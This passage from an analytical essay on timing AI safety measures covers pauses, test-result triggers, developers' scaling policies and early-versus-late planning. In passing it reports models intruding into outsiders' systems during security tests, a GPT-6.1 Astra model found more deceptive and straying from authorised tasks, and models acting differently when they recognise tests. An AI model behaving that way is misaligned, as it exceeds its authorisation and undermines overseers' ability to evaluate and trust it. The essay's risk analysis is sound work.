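That comparison is only as reliable as its estimate of how much safety research reduces risk. Gan derives this estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating those rules as a 12-month pause. This implies that one month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. No experiment has measured this effect. The 75 percent figure is also much higher than some others, including medians of 5 to 10 percent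 in surveys of AI researchers. Lowering both that figure and the ceiling by the same proportion would not change the required productivity, so better evidence about safety research would help the regulator more than a better estimate of the full-speed risk.

Even with the ceiling, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 percent if the hazard stayed at the permitted maximum for all 30 months. The learn-first policy does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

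### Pausing early or late

Bostrom sums up the timing he favors as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer should move quickly until it has a system with all the capabilities needed for a full launch, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Researchers could learn the most during this pause because they could study the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress would then slow as they solved the easier problems.

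In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a 12-month pause works best at the start, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. During the pause, the laboratory moves capability researchers' computing power to safety, and afterwards it resumes its original path. Pausing early helps most because the models are still fairly safe to operate and whatever researchers learn protects everything that follows. After about month 16, another month of research at the usual level adds more danger than it removes, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development is left to protect.

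The two papers differ partly because they make different assumptions about when the danger arises. In Bostrom's main models, the AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so holding back a finished system is safe, except that people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. In Gan's model, each month with a capable model in operation carries some risk. The intrusions during security tests in 2026 are a reason to take Gan's assumption seriously, since those models reached outsiders' systems without a public launch.

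Bostrom's advice becomes more attractive if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier findings go out of date. Gan tests a case in which productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost by the end. The best time to start then moves to month 9, but waiting until then only lowers the remaining risk from 30 to 27 percent.

Slowing AI development without learning anything in the meantime can increase the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that faster development shortens the time society spends at each level of technology. If one of those levels carries a monthly risk, spending more months there raises the total risk. In Gan's scenario, one set of limits on capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

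A pause can also fail in ways that neither calculation includes. Bostrom warns that development could move to military projects or less cautious countries, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. Faster chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading company giving up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

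### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried something close to this. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

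In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks.

The gap exists partly because research continues while one training run is postponed. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, so the run can begin in January with better methods than it would have used in November. Computing power also keeps growing. Under the assumptions of Gan's scenario, a laboratory that halted all capability research for six weeks at the start would reach the final milestone only about 15 days later, because it would resume with more computing power and partly catch up.

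The crossing date is when the first developer reaches the threshold, so a delay at Anthropic has little effect on it if OpenAI or Google would get there at about the same time. A delay would matter more if Anthropic were well ahead, or if its discoveries were helping competitors advance.

A delay of two or three days could be worthwhile for society even if it improves safety only slightly, because the public loses only a few days of benefits. Anthropic may lose more by falling behind its rivals. But if safety researchers work at their usual pace, they gain only two or three more days before the danger arrives, which in Gan's scenario would remove less than 1 percent of later hazard. Six weeks of additional safety research at the usual level would remove about 11 percent, but only if it protected every developer's models. To get closer to that result, Anthropic would have to move people and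 computing power to safety work and share the findings with other developers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, calling them "a good first step" but saying that companies needed to use the time for serious preventative controls (Fortune, 2026). Adler also wanted all the leading developers to pace their work predictably, in a way outsiders could verify. This would remove the largest limit on what one company can achieve alone, which is that a competitor can cross the threshold while it waits.

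## Acting on test results instead of a date

The start-date formula needs only a forecast and a cost ratio. Developers and public institutes also test models as they appear, so a planner can replace the fixed date with a *trigger*, a level of evidence from these tests at which the measure starts. Test results are sometimes wrong, so acting on the first alarming one may start the measure years too soon, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed to the harm.

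### Shiryaev's quickest-detection problem

Factory engineers faced this choice long before AI developers did. A machine goes out of adjustment at an unknown moment, and the only sign is a slight change in the measurements of its products. Stopping the machine when nothing is wrong wastes production, but stopping it too late means more faulty goods. In 1963 the mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the best time to raise the alarm, and *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out his solution.

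In Shiryaev's problem, an unseen change has the same chance of happening in every period, and the watcher pays for false alarms and for delay. After each measurement, the watcher updates p, the probability that the change has already happened, in two steps:

1. Allow for a change since the last measurement. If the hazard is ρ, p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. Multiply the odds of a change, p/(1 − p), by the number of times likelier the new measurement is after a change than before one.

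Shiryaev proved that the watcher should raise the alarm as soon as p reaches a fixed level. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that this rule is exactly optimal when the hazard is constant. For many other forecasts, it gets close to optimal as the watcher tolerates fewer false alarms.

Shiryaev gave every false alarm the same penalty, while the start-date formula applies a penalty of c for each month of acting too early. With a constant hazard, the two are equivalent on average. At a hazard of 2 percent a month, a planner who acts too early always has an average of 50 months left until the crossing, so the expected penalty for a false alarm is 50c. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) expresses the penalties for delay and false alarms in terms of p. For this planner, the expected penalty is d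 × p for each month of waiting and 50c × (1 − p) for acting.

Without test results, p is F(t), the forecast probability of a crossing by date t. The planner then acts when F(t) reaches c/(c + d), as in the quantile rule. *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Ford, James and Molloy, 2019) confirms that Shiryaev's rule sets a fixed date for acting if the measurements look the same before and after the change.

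The prospect of more test results raises the best trigger when the measure is hard to withdraw. Waiting a month brings another result, which may show that the last one was a mistake, and a planner who has already acted can't use it. If the planner could switch the measure on and off every month without loss, acting now would not rule anything out, and c/(c + d) would remain the right trigger.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies a related theory to AI regulation. If wrongly restricting AI has a much lower expected cost than wrongly allowing it, the regulator should restrict it at once. If wrongly allowing it has the much lower expected cost, the regulator should allow it. If neither cost is much lower, the regulator should wait and monitor. When tests are uninformative, there is no case for waiting, and the decision depends only on the expected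 costs. Kaivanto suggests that public distrust of science has the same effect, because each interest group then ignores the evidence and follows its own view of the costs.

### A monthly test with false alarms

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that a model will cross the threshold, and the planner tests the leading models monthly. Once a model has crossed, the test is positive 80 percent of the time. Before that, it gives a false positive 10 percent of the time.

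In 1,000 hypothetical first months, a model would cross the threshold in 20. The test would be positive in 16 of those 20 months and in 98 of the other 980. Since 16 of the 114 positives would be correct, one positive result raises the probability that a model has crossed the threshold from 2 to about 14 percent. By the next test, that probability rises to almost 16 percent because a model may have crossed in the meantime. A second positive then raises it to about 60 percent.

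| Results so far | Probability that a model has crossed |
|---|---|
| Positive | 14% |
| Positive, negative | 4% |
| Positive, positive | 60% |
| Positive, positive, positive | 93% |

A trigger of 10 percent therefore means acting on the first positive result, while a trigger of 50 percent usually means waiting for two in a row. The next table compares these two triggers with plans that ignore the tests. It assumes that each month of acting too late is nine times as bad as each month of acting too early, and that the measure takes effect immediately and is permanent.

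| Plan | Chance of starting too early | Average early error | Average late error | Expected cost in burden-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | 100% | 50 months | None | 50 |
| Start in month 6, when F(t) passes 10% | 89% | 44 months | 9 days | 47 |
| Trigger of 10% | 83% | 42 months | 1 day | 42 |
| Trigger of 50% | 32% | 16 months | 1.1 months | 26 |

At this cost ratio, c/(c + d) is 10 percent, yet the 50 percent trigger has a far lower cost than the 10 percent one because most first positives are false and one more month of testing exposes most of them. The best trigger is a little over 60 percent, but its cost is almost the same as at 50 percent.

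The ranking depends on the cost ratio and how easily the planner can withdraw the measure. If a late month counted as 99 burden-months instead of 9, acting on the first positive would have an expected cost of 46, compared with 126 for the 50 percent trigger. If the planner could switch the measure on and off freely, a 10 percent trigger at the original ratio would have an expected cost of only about 11. People who agree about the tests may therefore disagree about how much evidence a measure needs because they disagree about whether anyone could repeal it.

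### Time to put the measure in place

Few measures take effect on the day of a test result. The table below shows the expected costs when work begins at the trigger and takes some time to finish. A planner who follows the forecast alone begins work early enough for the measure to take effect in month 6, or immediately if there is too little time for that.

| Time needed | Forecast alone | Begin at 10% | Begin at 50% |
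|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 42 | 26 |
| 3 months | 47 | 44 | 44 |
| 6 months | 47 | 49 | 62 |
| 18 months | 60 | 77 | 139 |

In this example, waiting for a positive result is a mistake for a statute that takes 18 months, because the law would arrive long after most of the crossings the test detects. Tests are most useful for measures that are quick to introduce. Building a six-month safeguard in advance and switching it on at a 50 percent trigger would lower the expected cost from 47 to 26 burden-months, so the advance work is worth up to 21 burden-months, even if the safeguard sits unused for years.

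### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known case for triggers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep users from easily getting that help.

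Karnofsky argued that these commitments avoid slowing AI down before a danger appears. People who disagree about whether or when the danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A commitment also gives the developer a reason to prepare the safeguard beforehand, and that preparation makes a large difference in the table above.

Sarma and colleagues caution against treating milestones as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI models have passed professional exams and attracted users at record speed. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the best scores rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. But no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues would instead use milestones to prompt a reassessment, for instance when AI models can complete software projects lasting several weeks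 on their own.

This history is a good reason to doubt that governments will respond to a milestone just because it is impressive. It is weaker evidence about whether if-then commitments work, because governments had not promised to do anything when a model passed an exam. The developers that did attach responses to thresholds provide a more direct test of such commitments.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

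Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first use of that level. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. Its policy required them if a model reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below that threshold. In effect, the protections applied once Anthropic could no longer dismiss the chance that a model had reached the threshold, even if that chance was far from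 high.

A low trigger made sense here because the burden was light. The main safeguard affecting users was a set of programs that check requests and answers, blocking a narrow class of weapons-related information. They required moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how quickly data can leave the computers that store them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

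Anthropic had also done much of the slow work in advance. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing when its existing model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, because it expected models to come closer to the threshold soon. The safeguards were therefore ready when the evidence became unclear.

Further testing did not settle the question. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached thresholds but nobody could say whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available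 before they finish.

The monthly example shows why passing an easy test is only weak evidence of a crossing. If the test came back positive 60 percent of the time before a crossing, instead of 10 percent, a first positive would raise the probability that one had occurred from 2 percent to less than 3 percent.

### How the 2026 policy treats uncertainty

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July acknowledges that the company can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, but it doesn't set a test score that would decide the question. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It has also promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it once said it might remove.

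This approach suits ambiguous evidence better than a simple pass mark, because a developer can explain how several weak results fit together. It also gives the developer more discretion, so two companies could look at the same results and disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. The policy acknowledges this problem and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments, probably through regulation.

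In the same rewrite, Anthropic stopped promising to meet every safety standard regardless of what its competitors do. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

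Anthropic's point is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little if a close rival continues. But Karnofsky's case depends on people believing that developers will respond as promised when the trigger is reached. If a developer can drop the response once it becomes burdensome, outsiders should rely less on the commitment in their own plans.

The policy's main successes and failures fit the lead-time table fairly well. By Anthropic's account, it led the company to develop ASL-3 safeguards, which proved practical for one company to introduce. It did much less to get governments or the rest of the industry to act together when models reached a threshold, partly because the company could not show that its own models had done so.

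### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In August 2026 the company paused some work on the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI added safety testing after determining that the model could reach the threshold. Like Anthropic, it acted on the possibility that its model would cross a threshold.

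OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the model met the threshold. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. The company also restricted the model's most powerful hacking skills to a small group of trusted testers. The trigger led to a short delay and a restricted release rather than a ban.

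Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

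OpenAI therefore shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, while the earlier delay was over a dangerous ability. Behaviour can improve from one version to the next, so shelving a model need not start a lasting restriction. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. If the bad test results were a false alarm, the main loss was about a month's use of one model, compared with an average of 50 months in the example. It makes sense for a developer to hold back one version on much weaker evidence than a legislature would need to pass a permanent law.

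### Tests that miss a dangerous ability

The monthly example assumes that the test's mistakes are independent, so a test that misses a crossing in May still has an 80 percent chance of detecting it in June. In practice, a test may miss an ability every time for the same reason. Anthropic (2026) records that some of its early tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason in steps or choosing the best of several attempts. The company considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models low, but repeating such a test would not have corrected the error.

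Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the monthly test cannot detect the ability and comes back positive 10 percent of the time whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. After two years of negative results, a planner who allows for that chance would put the probability of a crossing at about 11 percent, while one who trusted the test completely would put it at 0.6 percent. The first planner would therefore reach a 10 percent trigger without seeing a positive result.

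Models that recognise tests create a similar problem, since they may behave differently when nobody is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and advises reading the results alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. A planner can respond by adding a backstop date to the trigger. If no positive result appears by then, the planner must either start the measure or produce new evidence that the test works.

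A very weak test can also create false confidence that a crossing has happened. Ford and colleagues show that if results differ too little before and after a crossing, the updated probability can climb towards certainty even when none has occurred, because the forecast raises it every month and the results are too weak to bring it back down. At a 2 percent hazard, this could happen with a test that gives positives 15 percent of the time after a crossing and 10 percent before it. The planner would appear to be responding to evidence but would be acting mostly on how much time had passed.

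The time between tests matters too. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work that might miss what a model could do. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between tests, the change delays the first test that could detect the crossing by an average of a month and a half. More careful testing can justify that delay only if it makes the results considerably more reliable.

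### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Developers also revise the thresholds themselves. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI that can do AI research into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. In 2026 it clarified how to measure that speed-up and revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. As of July 2026, the company would consider the research threshold met if either of two things were true:

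- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI capabilities were advancing, or the company expected them to advance, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research.

Some of these changes made the thresholds clearer. The earlier wording about speed could have referred either to progress in AI or to the productivity of researchers, and doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. A threshold based on observed progress is also met late, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. Including expected progress lets the company act sooner, but makes the decision depend more on judgement.

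Revising a threshold is more worrying when a model is already close to it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise depended on comparing models, which is easier than judging whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it required only a report, which is a light burden.

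Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has moved a threshold because it learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient. A developer could make this easier to judge by testing its next model against both the old and new thresholds and publishing the results. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer would have to explain why the response the old threshold required is no longer necessary.

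## Planning for an early or a late arrival

A measure has one start date, but governments, charities and researchers can divide their effort between preparing for very powerful AI to arrive soon and preparing for it to take decades. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, the Oxford University philosopher Toby Ord compares the problem to that of a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. It would be irresponsible for the mayor to act as if the volcano won't erupt just because experts find that credible too. The town probably needs both an evacuation plan, which would help if the volcano erupted soon, and earthworks to divert the lava, which take years to build and would help only if it erupted later.

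### Probability times leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the word *leverage* for the impact that a strategy can be expected to have if a given scenario happens. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) For a planner with a little more time or money to spend, leverage is the good that one extra unit of effort would do in that scenario. The planner should spend the next unit on the scenario with the highest value of

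probability × leverage

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives within five years. An extra month of work on early arrival does 3 units of good if AI arrives early, and an extra month on late arrival does 1 unit if it arrives late. Multiplying each benefit by its probability gives an expected benefit of 0.6 units for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival, so the next month should go to late arrival, despite the smaller benefit if it happens. If the chance of early arrival were 50 percent, the expected benefits would be 1.5 and 0.5 units, and the month should go to early arrival.

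Leverage usually falls as more people work on a scenario, because they take the best opportunities first. A large funder should therefore move effort between the scenarios until probability times leverage is the same for both. Suppose the figures above apply when both scenarios receive the same effort, and that doubling the effort on a scenario halves its leverage. Early arrival should then get 43 percent of the total effort if its probability is 20 percent, and 75 percent if its probability is 50 percent. A single researcher has too little effect on leverage to need such a split and can work only on the scenario with the higher product.

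### How far forecasts differ

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports one of the earliest. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expected three to six years later, would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories.

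A panel surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting world events, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI, which has two parts:

- A commercially available AI model outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
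- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a model exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

The table adds two forecasts from Ord's essay. One is Ord's own, and the other is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting powerful AI soon.

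| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | Could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
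| Panel experts | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 | 50% interval: 2039 to 2065 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Legg's timetable puts even full AGI in the early 2030s, when the panel's experts think their own milestone is unlikely. The panel's dates also leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

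The forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he sees only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Ord thinks everyone should hold a similarly broad forecast, because nobody has good grounds to dismiss so many well-informed people who disagree.

Recent experience is a reason to shift some probability towards an early arrival. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

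The panel's short-term forecasts show the same tendency. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about AGI, so an underestimate of this year's models does not show how far to move a median of 2050.

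A planner deciding when to start a particular safeguard needs a separate forecast for the harm it addresses, because none of these milestones is tied to a specific harm. A model could become able to break into defended networks years before it meets any of the definitions.

### Reasons to favour the early end

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each can make a larger difference. They also know more about the conditions they are preparing for, since the leading companies, the technology and the government will probably be much the same as today. Forethought adds that many people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading developers, which gives them influence they may later lose to governments or to companies in China.

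The danger may also be greater if AI arrives early. Forethought expects progress to be faster after an early arrival, because AI will probably automate software research, where improvements can feed back quickly, before it automates the slower work of making chips. Developers plan to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, but this works less well if capabilities increase rapidly. When the risk is higher, safety work can usually reduce it by more, though a danger could also arrive so fast that nothing helps.

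Another argument is that late arrival leaves room to correct mistakes. If AI has not arrived by 2028, people who prepared for that date have lost a few years but can turn to slower projects, whereas those who prepare for 2040 cannot recover if it arrives in 2028. This is a good reason to do urgent things first, but some slow work also has to begin now. Forethought's examples include building up expertise in AI safety in China and supporting junior politicians who may later reach influential offices.

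Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival. He directs his criticism at people who already work on AI risk, because he suspects they may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and begun to bet on it.

### Reasons to favour the late end

If AI arrives later, people will have more resources for reducing its risks. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and carries out much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, its resources would become two to six times as large. Researchers would also understand the problem better and have time to train newcomers and start large projects. But governments and other funders would probably be doing more by then, which would leave fewer good opportunities for everyone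 else.

Slow projects lose less of their value than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have without a deadline. It is still the better choice if, without a deadline, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that takes effect at once. Ord once thought he might not have time to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but it came out in 2020 and drew many people into the field. AI governance was a new field about ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners.

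Such successes are easier to remember than projects that came too late or failed, so they do not show how well a typical slow project does. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance of early arrival.

Late arrival also changes which plans make sense. If AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may have failed. Ord therefore advises people to put less weight on plans that depend on who is in charge now, and to avoid giving warnings that would discredit them if AI took longer to arrive.

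### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates two ways of improving the long-term future, each of which is a product of two numbers:

- **Takeover impact** is the reduction in the chance that AI takes over, multiplied by the value of the future if it does not.
- **Trajectory impact** is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

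People who argue for the early end usually discuss only how much they can reduce the risk, and leave out how good the future would be if they succeeded. Two of Forethought's researchers estimated that value separately. Both found it highest for 2035, by 29 percent in one estimate and 54 percent in the other, compared with 2027. Very early arrival makes it more likely that a tiny group seizes power, while very late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. (One of the totals for 2045 contains an arithmetic slip, but correcting it leaves the order unchanged.)

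Someone who could lower the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve this larger reduction, but funders probably cannot, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a short time.

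| Kind of work | Scenario with the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Direct work to prevent a takeover | Nearer 2027 |
| Funding to prevent a takeover | Nearer 2035 |
| Improving a future without a takeover | Nearer 2045 |

Improving the future matters more in late-arrival scenarios because AI is less likely to take over, so the improvements are less likely to be wasted.

These estimates cover only leverage, so a planner still has to multiply them by the probability of each scenario. They are also very uncertain. Forethought calls the note rough and says 2027 could have come first if it had made the estimates on a different day. The note is from January 2026, almost two years before the end of 2027. Work that begins in December 2026 has only a little over half that time to take effect, which weakens the case for any project aimed at an early arrival that needs more than a year.

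### Why most people might still focus on early arrival

One published reply to Ord accepts that forecasts should be broad but argues that most people should still work on early arrival. It gives about a 25 percent chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. At 50 percent, a five-year project has to do twice as much good as an immediate one to be worth choosing, compared with 1.25 times at Ord's 20 percent. (The two figures are for different milestones, and automated research would probably come before Ord's transformative AI.)

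The reply also argues that work on early arrival remains useful if AI arrives late, while work on late arrival transfers less well to an early one. In the example with a 20 percent chance of early arrival, a month of work on late arrival is worth 0.8 units. A month of work on early arrival is worth 0.6 units, plus 0.8 times the good it does if AI arrives late. Work on early arrival is therefore the better choice if it does more than 0.25 units of good when AI arrives late, a quarter as much as work designed for late arrival.

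This is plausible for research on how to test and monitor models, since the methods and the researchers will still be there in 2035. It is less plausible for a detailed agreement with the companies that happen to be ahead in 2027. Some early work could also do harm if AI arrives late, for example by helping a safety-minded company compete and thereby speeding up the race.

The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. The reply gives most weight to the objection that a large share of effort should go to improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI arrives late. Forethought says much the same, and also favours having experienced people who work directly on takeover risk plan for an early arrival. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how likely AI is to arrive within five years and how much work on issues other than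 takeover matters.

### RAND's account of the asymmetry argument

A common argument for preparing early does not require an estimate of leverage. According to this argument, too little preparation is worse than too much, so planners should assume that AI will arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against this reasoning.

If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments might respond chaotically. If it arrived in 2050, a country that had prepared in the 2020s would merely have built its testing laboratories and hired its technical experts early, and could use both in the meantime.

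This comparison pairs one of the least harmful ways of acting too early with one of the most harmful ways of acting too late. Sarma and colleagues list several losses from acting too early that it omits. Money spent on speculative scenarios is not available for present problems. Strict rules can hold back open-source development and weaken the defensive uses of AI. Because these losses are spread out and slow to appear, people tend to give them less weight than a vivid disaster.

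The objection that the argument can justify almost any precautionary spending is less of a problem once planners count the costs of acting early. In the 36-month example, raising the cost of a late month from 9 to 999 burden-months moves the start date from month 13 to month 3, but no finite cost would move it to today.

Spending has a similar limit. Suppose each safety programme costs $1 billion, the best one lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each further programme achieves half as much as the one before. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the best programme is worth $10 billion and the fourth $1.25 billion, but the fifth is worth less than it costs. If the catastrophe would cost ten times as much, seven programmes would be worth funding, and if it would cost a thousand times as much, 14 would be. The limit depends heavily on how quickly further spending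 becomes less useful, and supporters of the argument seldom estimate that rate.

If the loss is treated as unlimited, the right-hand side of the start-date formula, c/(c + d), falls to zero, and any programme that lowers the risk at all is worth funding, whatever it costs. But the same reasoning can justify doing nothing, if someone claims that a restriction might lead to a permanent dictatorship or stop AI from preventing extinction from some other cause. Multiplying by probabilities cannot settle a choice between two unlimited losses. Anyone who uses the asymmetry argument should therefore put a finite figure on the loss, even if it is enormous.

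Sarma and colleagues recommend actions that are useful whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as training experts, tracking capabilities and setting up international forums. They also warn that waiting to see how AI affects jobs will work only if change is slow, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. Their advice is good for cheap preparations, but it is not enough to decide whether to impose a ban, which is very valuable in some scenarios and very harmful in others.

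### Maximin and minimax regret

When experts disagree this much, a planner may prefer a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the planner knows only that a crossing will happen within the next 120 months. The measure has a burden of 1 a month and would prevent harm of 10 a month after the crossing, so the cost ratio is 1 to 9.

*Maximin* means choosing the plan with the least bad worst case. Whatever the start date, the worst case is that a model crosses the threshold today. The total loss over the whole period would then be 120 if the measure started at once, and 9 more for each month of waiting. Under maximin, the planner should therefore start at once. This would be true even if the harm prevented were only slightly greater than the measure's burden, or if the chance of a crossing today were one in a million, because the choice doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is or how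 much the planner gives up to guard against it.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, takes account of what the planner gives up. Regret is the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost, given when the crossing happened. If the measure starts in month t, the largest possible regret is the greater of two amounts:

- 120 − t, if the crossing comes at the very end and the measure was early
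- 9t, if the crossing comes today and the measure was late

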